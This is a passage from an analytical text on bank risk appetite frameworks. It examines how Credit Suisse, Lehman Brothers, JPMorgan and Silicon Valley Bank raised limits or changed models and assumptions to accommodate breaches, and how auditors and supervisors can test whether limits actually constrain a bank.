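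In January 2021 the credit risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating. The bank's guidelines capped potential exposure to a fund with the new rating at $10 million, but the department recommended raising Archegos's limit from $20 million to $50 million, just above the model's estimate of $46 million at the time. By the time the investment bank's CRO signed the increase on February 9, the estimate had passed $700 million.

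The department doubled the scenario limit to $500 million in the same review and gave no separate reason. The investment bank's CRO had to sign off on scenario breaches above $125 million, and the bank-wide chief credit officer on those above $1 billion. In January, Archegos's largest scenario exposure was $1.46 billion, which exceeded the old limit by $1.21 billion but the new one by only $960 million. On these figures, the higher limit meant that the bank-wide chief credit officer no longer had to sign off on the breach.

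#### The last weeks

In February the credit risk department asked for about $1 billion of additional margin. The head of the business's risk team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank had calculated that the rules it already applied to Archegos's ordinary share purchases would require $3 billion of additional margin if applied to the swaps. The same manager had an analyst design less strict terms, which required about $1.3 billion. Archegos put off discussing them and later canceled three calls about them at the last minute.

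On March 8 the committee learned that Archegos held $20 billion of positions in the swap business, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client. It wanted Archegos moved to the new margin terms within a couple of weeks, and it wanted the bank to request another $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Nobody could later recall where that figure came from, and the bank never collected the money. Between March 11 and 19 the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion from the gains on its swaps. The contract required those payments if Archegos asked for them, but the bank didn't use its right under the same contract to call for more initial margin on three days' notice.

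Archegos's largest holdings, including the media company ViacomCBS, then fell sharply. On March 24 Credit Suisse calculated that Archegos would owe it more than $2.5 billion the next day, and Archegos said it couldn't pay. Credit Suisse's group CRO and the head of its investment bank both recalled first hearing of Archegos that evening. Archegos defaulted the following day. It told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions, supported by $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money.

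### Why nobody forced a reduction

Credit Suisse staff had some reason to distrust the figures for potential exposure. The bank changed the model that calculated them in January 2020, and some of the large figures that followed came from bad data. Staff came to respond to high figures by investigating them slowly or ignoring them, as a rule. The model was poor, but its worst error for Archegos was understating the risk. On March 5, 2021, less than three weeks before the default, it estimated potential exposure at about $220,000.

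Distrust explains the inaction on only one of the limits. The staff considered scenario exposure the more helpful measure, and it had been over its limit almost every week since July. In February 2021 they also ran the old model, from before the change, and it gave $195 million, nearly four times the new limit. (The scenarios had a serious flaw of their own. They assumed that all shares in a market fell together, so when Archegos added bets against share indexes, its measured exposure fell although its few huge holdings could still collapse alone.)

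Fear of losing the client explains more, because it appears in staff messages at nearly every step. That fear was poor commercial judgment, since Archegos brought Credit Suisse about $16 million of revenue in 2020 and the loss equaled more than 300 years of revenue at that rate. Archegos also had little reason to leave for better terms. Credit Suisse charged Archegos an average swap margin of 5.9 percent in September 2020, while the head of the business's risk team understood that other banks were charging 15 to 20 percent. In October, Archegos told the bank that all its other brokers adjusted their margins as prices changed.

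By February 2021 Credit Suisse had a better reason to move carefully, because an analyst had warned that Archegos might have to sell everything if every bank raised its margins at once. That risk was a much stronger reason to have acted the previous autumn. Most banks are afraid of losing large clients, which is partly why they have independent risk staff. At Credit Suisse those staff repeated the business's argument when they asked for the higher risk appetite.

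Understaffing also contributed. The analyst who covered Archegos on the business's risk team had about 100 clients. Neither of the two heads of the prime brokerage business, which served hedge funds, thought he was responsible for American swap clients, although both received weekly reports showing Archegos's exposures. These problems explain the slow work at lower levels, but not the decisions of the senior executives who discussed Archegos twice in committee.

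All of them could wait because a breach had no automatic consequence. Traders didn't check a client's limits before trading, so they kept adding to positions that were already in breach. Approvals often came too late to matter. In September 2020, for example, a senior credit officer approved an excess from June. When internal auditors reviewed the credit risk department that October, they found 180 open active breaches with an average age of 47 days, and 824 passive ones with an average age of 100 days. The auditors blamed the delays partly on the lack of set timelines. The Australian companies that stayed outside their risk appetite for years had a similar problem.

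The UK subsidiary's October 6 deadline is the best test of this explanation because that case did carry a consequence. Within days, the deadline led to a request for a higher risk appetite. A deadline works only if an exception is at least as visible to senior people as the breach would have been.

The directors' committee concluded that the architecture of risk controls and processes was not lacking, and blamed the people who ignored what the systems showed them. That is fair about detection, since staff knew about the breaches for months and discussed them constantly, but less convincing about what came after. The committee itself recommended "concrete, non-discretionary parameters" for escalating breaches, which the bank would hardly have needed if its procedures had been complete. The committee was also made up of directors, and directors oversee the controls it was judging. In its *Final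 Notice* (2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority found breaches of four of its fundamental rules, including one that requires effective risk strategies and risk management systems.

Credit Suisse's £87 million fine was the UK bank regulator's highest up to then, even after the bank's settlement reduced it from £124.4 million, according to City A.M.'s *Credit Suisse hit with record £87m fine by UK bank regulator*. Goodman (2023), in *Record £87m fine handed to Credit Suisse*, also reports a $269 million payment to the US Federal Reserve.

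It is hard to know how much an earlier response would have saved, and the committee, which thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about its size, declined to guess. If Archegos had posted the $3 billion of extra margin and nothing else had changed, the loss would have been $2.5 billion. But Archegos might have refused to post it, or collapsed sooner with smaller positions. The bank could have changed its terms faster. It moved four clients to adjustable margins in the six months before the default and 195 in the 90 days after.

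Credit Suisse dismissed nine people and imposed penalties of about $70 million. It also began requiring a report to the chair of the board's risk committee whenever a business appealed a risk decision to a more senior risk manager. Under another new rule, potential-exposure breaches and temporary limit increases above $10 million would go to the executive board if they were still open after five days, and then to the board's risk committee. Under that rule, the April 2020 breach would have reached the executive board about eleven months before Archegos defaulted.

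In practice, the rule could send executives too many reports. The auditors had counted about 1,000 open breaches in October 2020. If even a tenth of those were large enough to qualify, executives would have had to pick out Archegos from 100 reports. A bank with that many breaches has to correct its bad data and unrealistic limits before a five-day deadline can help much.

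## Changing limits and appetites to fit the business

At the height of the financial crisis, one global financial firm exceeded its VaR limit, and the business asked the board to raise it. The board's risk committee refused. According to the Senior Supervisors Group's 2010 interviews, the committee's chair then spoke to the CRO every week about reducing VaR until the firm was back within its limit.

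The business may well have had a reasonable argument for raising the limit. VaR depends on how much prices have been moving, so it rises in a crisis even if nobody trades. If daily price swings double, a portfolio with a VaR of $40 million now has one of about $80 million. If the limit is $50 million, its managers would have to sell or hedge more than a third of the portfolio in a market with few buyers. But the portfolio's likely losses would have doubled too, and the bank wouldn't have more capital to absorb them. If a board raises its limits whenever markets become dangerous, those limits constrain risk only in calm markets. The Senior Supervisors Group doesn't report what the reduction cost, so its account is better evidence that a board can hold to a limit than that doing so leaves the bank better off.

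### When a revision is proper

Refusing every request to change a limit or appetite would also be a mistake. The Senior Supervisors Group found that the more developed frameworks were flexible, because a bank can't foresee every acquisition, product or market shock when its board sets the appetite for the year. The more advanced ones also required management to record changes to the framework and the decisions based on it. The supervisors wanted any move away from the original strategy to be deliberate, and a written record makes gradual drift easier to notice.

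A revision is easiest to justify when something other than the bank's wish for a bigger position has changed. Suppose the bank with $27 billion of capital loses $1 billion on bad loans. If nothing else changes, its permitted loss falls from $4 billion to $3 billion, and the executives have to cut the limits by a quarter on average.

New evidence can also justify a higher ceiling on lending. The bank has assumed it would lose 40 percent of each property loan that defaults. If several years of sales of repossessed buildings show a loss of 35 percent, the stress loss falls from 3.2 to 2.8 percent of the loans, and the $480 million limit allows about $17.1 billion of loans instead of $15 billion. The revision is proper if the bank would also have lowered the ceiling had the sales shown a loss of 45 percent.

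In an accommodating revision, someone starts from a position the bank already has or wants and looks for a limit, model or assumption that permits it. Such a revision comes with a memo and a signature, as other revisions do, so a reviewer can't identify it from the paperwork alone.

### Raising the limit at Lehman Brothers

Before filing for bankruptcy in September 2008, Lehman Brothers had raised its firm-wide risk limit three times in little more than a year. Valukas (2010) interviewed more than 250 people and traced each increase through emails and board papers for his report to the bankruptcy court, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*.

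In internal slides, Lehman Brothers defined its risk appetite as the amount it was "prepared to lose" in a year while still earning a minimum return and paying its staff adequately. The calculation started from projected revenue, so the limit was very sensitive to optimistic forecasts. In a simplified version, a firm that expects $20 billion of revenue and needs $16 billion for its costs and minimum profit can afford to lose $4 billion. If it raises its revenue forecast by 5 percent, to $21 billion, the limit rises by 25 percent, to $5 billion.

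Lehman's executive committee approved the limit. Management presented it to the board, but Valukas could not establish whether the directors approved it or were only told about it.

| Date | Firm-wide limit | Lehman's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | From $2.3bn to $3.3bn | Within the limit, with average use of $2.12bn in November |
| September 7, 2007 | From $3.3bn to $3.5bn | Over the limit for much of the summer, once a large property deal is counted |
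| January 14, 2008 | From $3.5bn to $4.0bn, backdated to December 3 | Over the limit during the autumn, by as much as 22 percent |

The increase at the end of 2006 is the easiest to defend. Lehman was within its limit, and its executives had openly decided to keep more risky investments on its own books. The directors heard about the higher limit in January 2007 and agreed that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete. But the CRO, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for a limit of only $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. Lehman had also changed how it calculated the limit, and the previous year's method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

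Lehman used up the new limit within months. In May 2007 it committed to buying Archstone, a large owner of apartment buildings, in a deal that included a $2.3 billion stake it hoped to resell quickly. Lehman normally counted a deal's risk as soon as it committed, but it left this stake out for almost three months because the risk staff kept getting figures they considered unreasonable and wanted a stable one. The risk was hard to measure, but leaving it out in effect counted one of the firm's largest risks as zero. Even a rough estimate would have put Lehman over its limit.

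The staff added Archstone in August. On August 28, Antoncic wrote that whether to raise the limit was still an open question, because revenue might slow in the fourth quarter, which would lower the limit under Lehman's formula. Lehman raised the limit by $200 million on September 7.

The increase was too small. On September 11 management told the board's finance and risk committee that Lehman was within its limit. This was true of the August average, but on the day of the meeting Lehman was $97 million over the new limit. By October 15 it was $769 million over. Christopher O'Meara, who briefed the board that day, told the directors that Lehman had exceeded the limit but gave them the previous month's average, which was $200 million over. He had also told staff to remove the limit from the usual chart. He told Valukas that he preferred to explain the excess in person and didn't want directors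 to conclude that Lehman was "out of bounds".

In January 2008 Lehman raised the limit from $3.5 billion to $4 billion and backdated the increase by six weeks, which erased any breach since December 3. To justify the increase, executives changed the calculation again and assumed revenue of $21 billion, 9 percent more than in 2007, while outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion. Valukas's financial advisers repeated the calculation with the previous year's assumptions and got a limit of about $2.5 billion, $1 billion lower than the old one. Managers told the directors that the revenue forecast was very aggressive, but the directors generally didn't know, or didn't remember, that the method had changed.

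Lehman's net assets grew from $373 billion in the last quarter of 2007 to $397 billion in the first quarter of 2008.

#### What the stress tests left out

Lehman's monthly stress tests show that leaving a measure alone can accommodate the business as effectively as changing it. The tests left out the firm's commercial property and private equity investments and, until late 2007, the loans it had promised but not yet made to heavily indebted companies. Omitting the promised loans seems to have been a mistake. Leaving out the other assets had made some sense when the tests began in about 2005, because those assets didn't trade freely and Lehman held few of them. Executives then bought many more without changing the tests.

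In January 2008, the finance and risk committee of Lehman's board saw test results with a worst-case loss of $3.2 billion. The committee's papers mentioned that the tests excluded property and private equity, but none of the directors whom Valukas asked recalled noticing. Later that year, Lehman's staff ran experimental tests that included the missing assets, but senior management never received the results. One test showed a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from property and private equity. Another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from assets that the regular tests had excluded.

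#### Whether Lehman broke its own rules

Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that Lehman had adequate procedures but chose to ignore them, raising its limits to suit its business goals when it should have kept its business within them. But the procedures themselves seem to have been inadequate. Most of the Lehman staff who discussed the matter with Valukas understood that senior management could cure a breach of the firm-wide limit by raising it, and on that understanding the increases followed the procedures. Valukas also found no good legal claim against the executives, partly because the limits had never legally bound them.

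Yet Lehman had assured its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it could not exceed the limit "under any circumstances", according to Valukas's testimony. In October 2007, SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent over the limit, and asked only whether the firm had escalated the breach properly.

Holding to the limit might not have saved Lehman. Valukas believes the firm would not have made the Archstone deal if it had observed its limits, but he says its failure had no single cause. By the autumn of 2007, Lehman could sell many of its property investments only at a substantial loss, so enforcing the limit would have helped most that spring, before it bought them.

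### Changing the model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2007 and 2008 the office bought protection against a broad fall in the financial health of large companies. In 2011 it decided to change that position with new trades in the opposite direction instead of selling the old ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* (2012). The new trades didn't match the old ones exactly, so the bank could lose money on the difference. It lost $1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2012 and $4.4 billion in the second. Journalists called the trader the "London Whale" because the positions were so large.

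*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the total loss at at least $6.2 billion. The bank's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, about four times per trading day. During one breach of a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, the bank introduced a new VaR model that halved the portfolio's measured risk.

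A model change that halves a desk's measured VaR can end a breach, but it also effectively doubles the desk's limit without anyone voting to raise it. Suppose a desk has a VaR limit of $100 million and a measured VaR of $110 million. Under the new model, its VaR is $55 million, so the desk can increase its positions by more than 80 percent before it reaches the limit. Under the old model, those larger positions would have a VaR of $200 million.

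Directors can fix this by reconsidering the limit whenever the model changes. If they were comfortable with positions that measured $100 million under the old model, and the same positions measure $50 million under the new one, the equivalent limit is $50 million. The desk, at $55 million, is still in breach. The directors may conclude from the new model that the positions are safer than they thought and leave the limit at $100 million, but they should recognize that this is a decision about appetite.

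JPMorgan also raised limits that had been breached. Senate investigators found, in a passage reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), that managers, risk staff and traders routinely received reports of the breaches. The bank mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit, and did not thoroughly review the portfolio in response. The office's traders, analysts and risk staff also repeatedly attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. Some of the people meant to resist the business were helping it, as at Credit Suisse, which moved Archegos to a milder scenario during a breach.

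Changing a model can also mislead people outside the bank. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that JPMorgan's disclosures about the office's VaR may not have adequately informed investors of the risk. If a bank changes its model between two quarterly reports and doesn't restate the earlier figure, shareholders can't tell whether a lower VaR is due to smaller positions or the new model.

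### Changing an assumption at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money, and it put most of those deposits into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank and reviewed its failure, SVB had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of its deposits.

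*Duration* is roughly the average number of years until money falls due. It also approximates the percentage by which an asset or debt changes in value when interest rates move by one percentage point. For a simple bank:

loss from a rise in rates ≈ rise in rates × (duration of assets × assets − duration of deposits × deposits)

Deposits reduce the loss because a customer who leaves money in a low-paying account for years is lending to the bank cheaply, and that funding is worth more when other borrowing becomes expensive. The size of the reduction depends on how long the bank assumes customers will stay.

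A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of shareholders' money. Its assets have a duration of five years, so a rise of two percentage points in interest rates would cut their value by about $10 billion. The bank's limit is a loss of 30 percent of shareholders' money.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Benefit from deposits | Net loss | Share of shareholders' money |
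|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.8bn | $8.2bn | 82% |
| 3 years | $5.4bn | $4.6bn | 46% |
| 4 years | $7.2bn | $2.8bn | 28% |

If the bank has been assuming three years, it is well over its limit, but it can get within the limit by assuming four instead, without selling any bonds.

Every bank has to assume how long its deposits will stay, because most depositors can leave whenever they like but many stay for years. SVB was entitled to revisit its assumption, but the spring of 2022 was an odd time to decide that its interest-rate risk was smaller, because rising rates give customers a reason to move their money somewhere that pays more. The Federal Reserve calls the new assumptions "counterintuitive", and SVB did lose deposits as rates rose that year.

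The bank's other decisions also make a purely technical explanation hard to believe. Over the same period, SVB removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. When it began failing its own liquidity stress tests in July 2022, it tried to arrange more funding but also switched to less conservative test assumptions. Its senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, not on any measure of risk.

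On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, when regulators closed it. Nobody could have expected a sensible deposit model to predict a run that fast. But if the bank's model had still shown the breach, managers might still have kept their hedges or sold bonds in 2022, before rates had risen much further.

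The Federal Reserve blames its own examiners as well as SVB's managers, though it has an interest in shifting the blame to the managers. The examiners rated the bank's handling of interest-rate risk satisfactory despite the repeated breaches, and didn't issue a formal finding on it until November 2022.

A limit that a bank breaches on and off for five years doesn't fit its business. SVB's breaches came from holding long-term assets funded by short-term deposits, so its directors could have approved more interest-rate risk or required management to hold shorter-term assets. Either would have been more honest than changing the assumption, which made the problem appear solved without a decision.

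### When the limit or the model is wrong

Bankers can fairly reply that some limits are badly set and some models are poor, and that people often discover this through a breach. JPMorgan's analysts had concluded that the old VaR model overstated risk, and they weren't necessarily acting in bad faith. A model that exaggerates risk stops a bank from making sound loans and leads staff to ignore alarms, as the faulty exposure figures did at Credit Suisse.

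The usual way to check a VaR model is to count the days when losses exceeded the model's estimate. With a 99 percent VaR, that should happen on about one day in a hundred. If a desk goes 500 trading days without such a loss, its VaR is probably too high, because with an accurate model this would happen only about 0.7 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 500, if the days are independent). But 100 days without one is very weak evidence that the VaR is too high, since this would happen 37 percent of the time with an accurate model.

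Collecting good evidence that a model is too conservative takes a couple of years, and the evidence has to come from positions like the current ones. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had recently changed its strategy, so its older results were a weak guide. The losses that followed make it hard to believe that the old model overstated the risk.

Correcting risk models can also let a bank take more risk than its board intended, even if every proposed correction is right. Suppose a bank has 100 risk models, and half of them overstate risk by 20 percent while the other half understate it by 20 percent. Managers complain about the models that overstate risk because those cause most of the breaches. If the risk staff fix all fifty of those and leave the others alone, the models go from being right on average to understating risk by 10 percent on average.

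Limits drift the same way. A business will quickly report a limit that is too low, but has little reason to mention one that is too high. A bank should therefore review its models and limits on a fixed schedule, including the ones nobody complains about, and should expect a good share of the reviews to end with a lower limit or a higher estimate of risk. If nearly every change over several years has let the businesses take more risk, directors should assume that complaints are driving the reviews.

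### A test for judging a revision

A director who has to vote on a revision usually can't check the mathematics, but can ask five fairly simple questions. (AI developers face similar questions when they revise a capability threshold that a new model is about to reach.)

| Question | Answer that supports the revision | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | Risk staff or auditors, after a scheduled review | The business that needs the room |
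| Was a breach open? | No, or the old limit stayed in force until the breach ended | Yes, and the revision ended the breach |
| Did the old and new measures run side by side? | Yes, for several months, and the board saw both | No, or the board saw only the new figure |
| Who validated the change? | Someone independent with the data and authority to reject it | The people who proposed it |
| Did exposure fall? | Yes, or the board knowingly approved the higher exposure | No, but the bank recorded the breach as cured |

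Lehman's limit increase at the end of 2006 does moderately well. The bank was within its existing limit and the directors knew the new figure, although the CRO had wanted a lower one. The January 2008 increase does badly on almost every count. It retroactively erased breaches, the directors never saw the $2.5 billion figure that the old assumptions would have produced, and the firm's assets kept growing. At JPMorgan, the office that held the positions was also pushing for less conservative risk measures, and the bank adopted the new model during a breach. At SVB, the new assumptions eliminated a breach while the bank was removing its hedges.

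Exposure is the most useful of the five because it is hard to disguise if the bank measures it in units that the revision doesn't affect. SVB's directors could have asked for the dollar value of its long-term bonds and of the hedges against them, since neither figure depends on how long depositors stay. For a derivatives desk, the equivalent might be the total amount of protection it has sold on each company.

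A harmless revision can also fail the test. Suppose the currency desk breaches its $50 million VaR limit, at $54 million. The head of the desk complains, and it turns out that a data supplier sent one wrong exchange rate. With the correct rate, the VaR is $47 million. The business asked for the change, a breach was open and exposure didn't fall, yet the bank should correct the figure. Risk staff can check the rate against another supplier's in a few minutes.

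The amount of proof a bank demands before changing a measure should depend on what is changing. Correcting a factual error requires only a quick independent check. If the bank is changing a judgment, such as how long customers will keep their deposits or which years of market history to use, it should compare the old and new figures for months and keep enforcing the old measure in the meantime.

Waiting to switch to a new risk model usually costs a bank little. A desk with a VaR of $110 million under the old model and a limit of $100 million would have to cut its positions by about 9 percent. If its full positions earn $20 million a quarter and the old model proves too conservative, waiting three months costs the bank about $2 million, plus the cost of trading. But waiting also stops the desk from nearly doubling its positions, which were already too large if the old model proves right.

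Sometimes a bank can't wait to change a limit, because selling in a panicked market to stay within it would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. The board can then raise the limit temporarily, as long as it doesn't change the risk model and sets a date for the old limit to return. The directors would then know how much extra risk they had accepted. The chair of the risk committee could still call the CRO every week.

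## Testing whether a framework constrains the bank

A risk appetite framework constrains a bank if the bank would have taken more risk without it. Nobody can observe what the bank would have done, so an auditor, director or supervisor has to look for signs that the framework influenced decisions, such as a loan that management reduced or a bonus it cut. The framework's documents are weak evidence, because a bank that ignores its limits can still have well-written documents.

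### Decisions the appetite changed

A good way to start is to ask the bank for several recent proposals that management changed or dropped because of its risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board suggests that supervisors ask directors and executives how risk appetite affected the bank's decisions, and review planning documents and board reports.

Suppose the head of property lending at the bank with $27 billion of capital wanted to lend a developer $900 million, but the bank lent $400 million, its limit for any one borrower. Dated emails in which the head argues for the larger loan and the risk staff refuse it are good evidence that the limit constrained the bank. A memo written after the deal, stating that the bank considered its risk appetite, is almost worthless as evidence.

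A manager who expects a cut can also ask for $900 million to get $400 million. The tester should therefore choose some decisions, perhaps the year's largest acquisition and the expansion of the fastest-growing business, and find out how much the risk appetite affected each.

A bank with no refusals may still have an effective limit, because lenders who know about it won't bother to propose a $900 million loan. In that case the loans should bunch just below the limit. If the bank has a dozen loans between $350 million and $400 million and none above, the limit is probably holding lenders back. If its largest loan is $180 million, lenders would probably have made the same loans without the limit.

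Minutes are harder to use as evidence of challenge, because directors can ask many questions and still approve everything, as ASIC saw in Australia. The tester can learn more by comparing management's draft of the risk appetite statement with the approved version and finding out who asked for each change. The tester should also interview the directors separately. At the invented bank, each should know that the board permits a loss of $4 billion in the severe scenario, and roughly how much the bank would lose in it today. If half of them don't, the board hasn't really set the appetite, even if the minutes record a unanimous vote.

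### Following breaches from detection to cure

An auditor can find unrecorded breaches by picking days at random, rebuilding the exposures from the trading and lending systems, and checking that every breach appears in the bank's breach log. Starting from the log would reveal only the breaches that somebody recorded. If the bank fails to record one breach in ten, a sample of 20 breaches has an 88 percent chance of including at least one unrecorded breach.

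For each breach, the auditor needs to know when the exposure crossed the limit, when someone noticed, who heard about it and when, what they decided, and when the exposure came back within the limit. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) says a bank should respond to a breach with an action plan that has clear objectives, timelines and responsibilities, and monitor whether people carry it out. One good practice in the draft is for the CRO to tell the chair of the risk committee about a limit breach immediately. That works only at a bank with few breaches, and Credit Suisse had about 1,000 open at once in October 2020.

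The average duration of breaches can mislead if it leaves out those still open. Suppose a bank had ten breaches last year. It closed nine of them in five days each, and the tenth has been open for 200 days. The average is five days for the closed breaches but almost 25 days for all ten, and the second figure will keep rising until the tenth is closed. The auditor should also apply the questions for judging a revision to every breach that ended because somebody raised the limit or changed the model.

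### Comparing limits with actual use

The ECB says in its draft that limits shouldn't be so high that banks have no real possibility of breaching them, and recommends that banks not adjust them too often to avoid breaches. An auditor can look for both faults by comparing several years of limits with several years of actual use.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Possible problem | Evidence that helps |
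|---|---|---|---|
| Use never passes half the limit | The limit guards against a rare event | The limit is too high, or the measure misses some of the risk | Use in a replayed crisis, and growth in the business plan |
| Use stays near 80 percent while exposure grows | The bank's capital grew as well | Someone raises the limit whenever the business needs room | Who asked for each increase, and when |
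| Use is above the limit in most months | A slow repair is on schedule | Directors accept more risk than they approved, or nobody could meet the limit | Dated targets from the board, and progress against them |

The second pattern is easy to miss. If property loans grow from $8 billion to $10 billion and then $12 billion, while the limit rises from $10 billion to $12.5 billion and then $15 billion, lenders use 80 percent of their limit every year. A director who sees only that percentage will be reassured, even though lending has grown by half.

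To find out whether a limit is too high, the auditor can lower it on paper and count how often the business would have breached it. Suppose the currency desk has a VaR limit of $50 million, and its VaR never passed $34 million last year. Even a $35 million limit wouldn't have stopped any trades, so the $50 million limit had no direct effect that year. But VaR rises in a crisis even if nobody trades, so the auditor should also recalculate VaR for the desk's current positions using market data from a year like 2008. If it would still stay under $50 million, the board should ask why the limit is so high.

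A limit that a bank always breaches is no more useful as a warning than a promise of full compliance. It can still be useful while the bank is fixing the problem, provided the bank is meeting targets with set deadlines.

### Pay after a breach

Suppose a desk breaches its limit and makes an extra $5 million on the excess position. If its traders receive 10 percent of their profits, their bonuses rise by $500,000. A penalty of $100,000 would leave them $400,000 better off for having breached the limit.

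The tester needs to see each person's total pay for the year of the breach and the years on either side, along with any promotions, because a manager can take $100,000 off a trader's bonus for the breach and put it back as a reward for teamwork. If every breach was passive, perhaps nobody deserved a penalty, so the tester should look first at the people who caused an active breach or failed to report one.

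According to Deloitte's *Fixing the foundations building risk culture and governance block by block*, the ECB's draft would have banks tie pay to targets that include fixing problems that auditors and supervisors find. This is a sensible target because someone outside the business decides when the problem is fixed. Under the draft, the CRO's pay should depend mainly on the objectives of the control functions, though it can depend partly on the performance of the whole bank.

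### What internal auditors check

Much of this testing falls to internal auditors, who often do only part of it. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) found that auditors generally tested whether a bank's practices matched its written procedures. Only a few firms also expected them to judge whether the limits were appropriate. An auditor who checks only procedures will not detect a limit that fails to constrain the bank, as long as the bank monitors it as required.

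A few audit departments gave the board an overall opinion each year on how the firm governed risk. Others gave it only a periodic digest of their work, a "report on audit reports", which the reviewers considered insufficient. About half the firms had hired outsiders to assess all or part of their risk governance. Outsiders have seen more banks, but they may want the bank to hire them again.

The ECB's draft says auditors should cover all of a bank's activities at least every five years, and the riskier ones more often. Five years is far too long to go without checking limits, given that Lehman raised its firm-wide limit three times in little more than a year. An auditor can compare limits with actual use every quarter with little effort, and leave interviews and tracing breaches for a longer review.

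### What reviews have found

The Financial Stability Board's 2013 review covered 36 large banks and broker-dealers. Supervisors judged each firm against common criteria, and nearly half missed at least one of the criteria for the risk management function. Among firms in emerging and developing economies, the figure was nearly 65 percent. Meeting every criterion is demanding, so these figures don't mean that half the firms had poor risk management.

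The risk appetite frameworks varied widely. Some were several years old and connected to budgets, pay and acquisitions. Other firms were still adding risks that are hard to measure, such as reputational damage, to theirs. The least developed frameworks didn't cover all the relevant subsidiaries or set a clear appetite for each business. Only a few firms had linked risk objectives to staff performance assessments.

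The Global Treasurer's *FSB Calls for More Work on Risk Governance* (2013) reports that very few firms could give clear examples of using their framework in strategic decisions. This is the most revealing finding in the review, because firms had good reason to give an example if they had one. The few that did cited decisions such as simplifying their operations. Firms also described very similar procedures for escalating breaches, but these descriptions are weak evidence that anyone followed the procedures.

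In 2015 the ECB examined 113 of the euro area's largest banks. Its supervisors read board papers and minutes, met senior staff and sat in on one or two board meetings. The ECB's *SSM supervisory statement on governance and risk appetite* (2016) concludes that most of the banks were still far from international best practice, despite major improvements. Most boards could improve the quality of their debate, and so their ability to challenge management. Some boards met too rarely or too briefly, and some directors received their papers too late. The statement also finds that most banks needed more robust and comprehensive risk appetite frameworks.

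Watching a board meeting gives better evidence than reading the minutes, although directors probably prepare more carefully when their supervisor is present. This makes the finding of weak debate more convincing, because debate at ordinary meetings was probably no better. But the comparison with best practice does not show how many of these frameworks failed to restrain anyone.

The ECB proposed its 2024 draft guide as a replacement for the 2016 statement. The draft includes good practices that supervisors had seen at banks, such as giving the board an appropriate number of measures, perhaps 20 to 40, or more at a complicated bank. In June 2026, the ECB announced that a report containing only good practices would replace the draft (ECB, 2026). It plans to publish the report in the first quarter of 2027, after the European Banking Authority finishes revising its governance guidelines. An auditor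 can still use the draft as a checklist but can't present it as a rule.

### What statistical studies can show

These reviews describe how banks run their frameworks, but supervisors also want to know whether banks with frameworks take less risk. Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk governance*, examined US bank holding companies that adopted stricter governance standards after regulators intervened. They found a "profound association" between boards' risk appetite practices and both performance and tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses.

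An association like this could arise even if the practices had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, half are well run. Over five years, a well-run bank has a 5 percent chance of a disastrous loss and a badly run one has a 15 percent chance, whether or not it has a risk appetite statement. Forty of the well-run banks adopt a statement, but only ten of the badly run ones do.

| | Well-run banks | Badly run banks | Expected disasters | Rate |
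|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a statement | 40 | 10 | 3.5 | 7% |
| Did not adopt one | 10 | 40 | 6.5 | 13% |

Banks that adopt a risk appetite statement suffer barely half as many disasters as banks that don't, although the statement has no effect. Researchers can adjust for size, capital and profitability, but management quality is much harder to measure.

Comparing each bank with itself before and after adoption removes differences between banks that don't change over time, but timing can still distort the result. The 2013 review found that the firms in the regions hardest hit by the financial crisis had made the most progress. A bank that adopts a framework after a terrible year will probably do better in the next few years anyway, and it may also have replaced its chief executive.

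How researchers measure adoption also matters, and the easiest evidence for them to use is what banks publish. Deloitte's *What's next for bank board risk governance?* assesses banks by their board risk committees' charters, and warns that a good charter doesn't necessarily mean high performance. Lehman had a defined risk appetite and a firm-wide limit in 2007, so a study that recorded only whether a bank had these would count Lehman as an adopter.

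A rule that applies only above a certain size offers a better test, because the bank doesn't choose whether to comply. Researchers could compare national banks just above the OCC's $50 billion threshold with those just below it, before and after the guidelines took effect. If the OCC raises the threshold to $700 billion, they could also check whether the thirty newly exempt institutions start taking more risk. Both tests would involve few banks. If a framework cut the five-year chance of disaster from 13 to 7 percent at 38 institutions, the expected number of disasters would fall from about five to fewer than three, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Daily share prices provide more data, but they reflect what investors believe about a bank's risk.

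The statistical evidence so far gives supervisors some reason to believe that risk appetite practices help, but it is much too weak for them to trust a particular bank's framework without testing it.

### Power's critique

Some critics fault the concept of risk appetite, or at least how organizations use it. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), accounting professor Michael Power argues that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure at the heart of the financial crisis.

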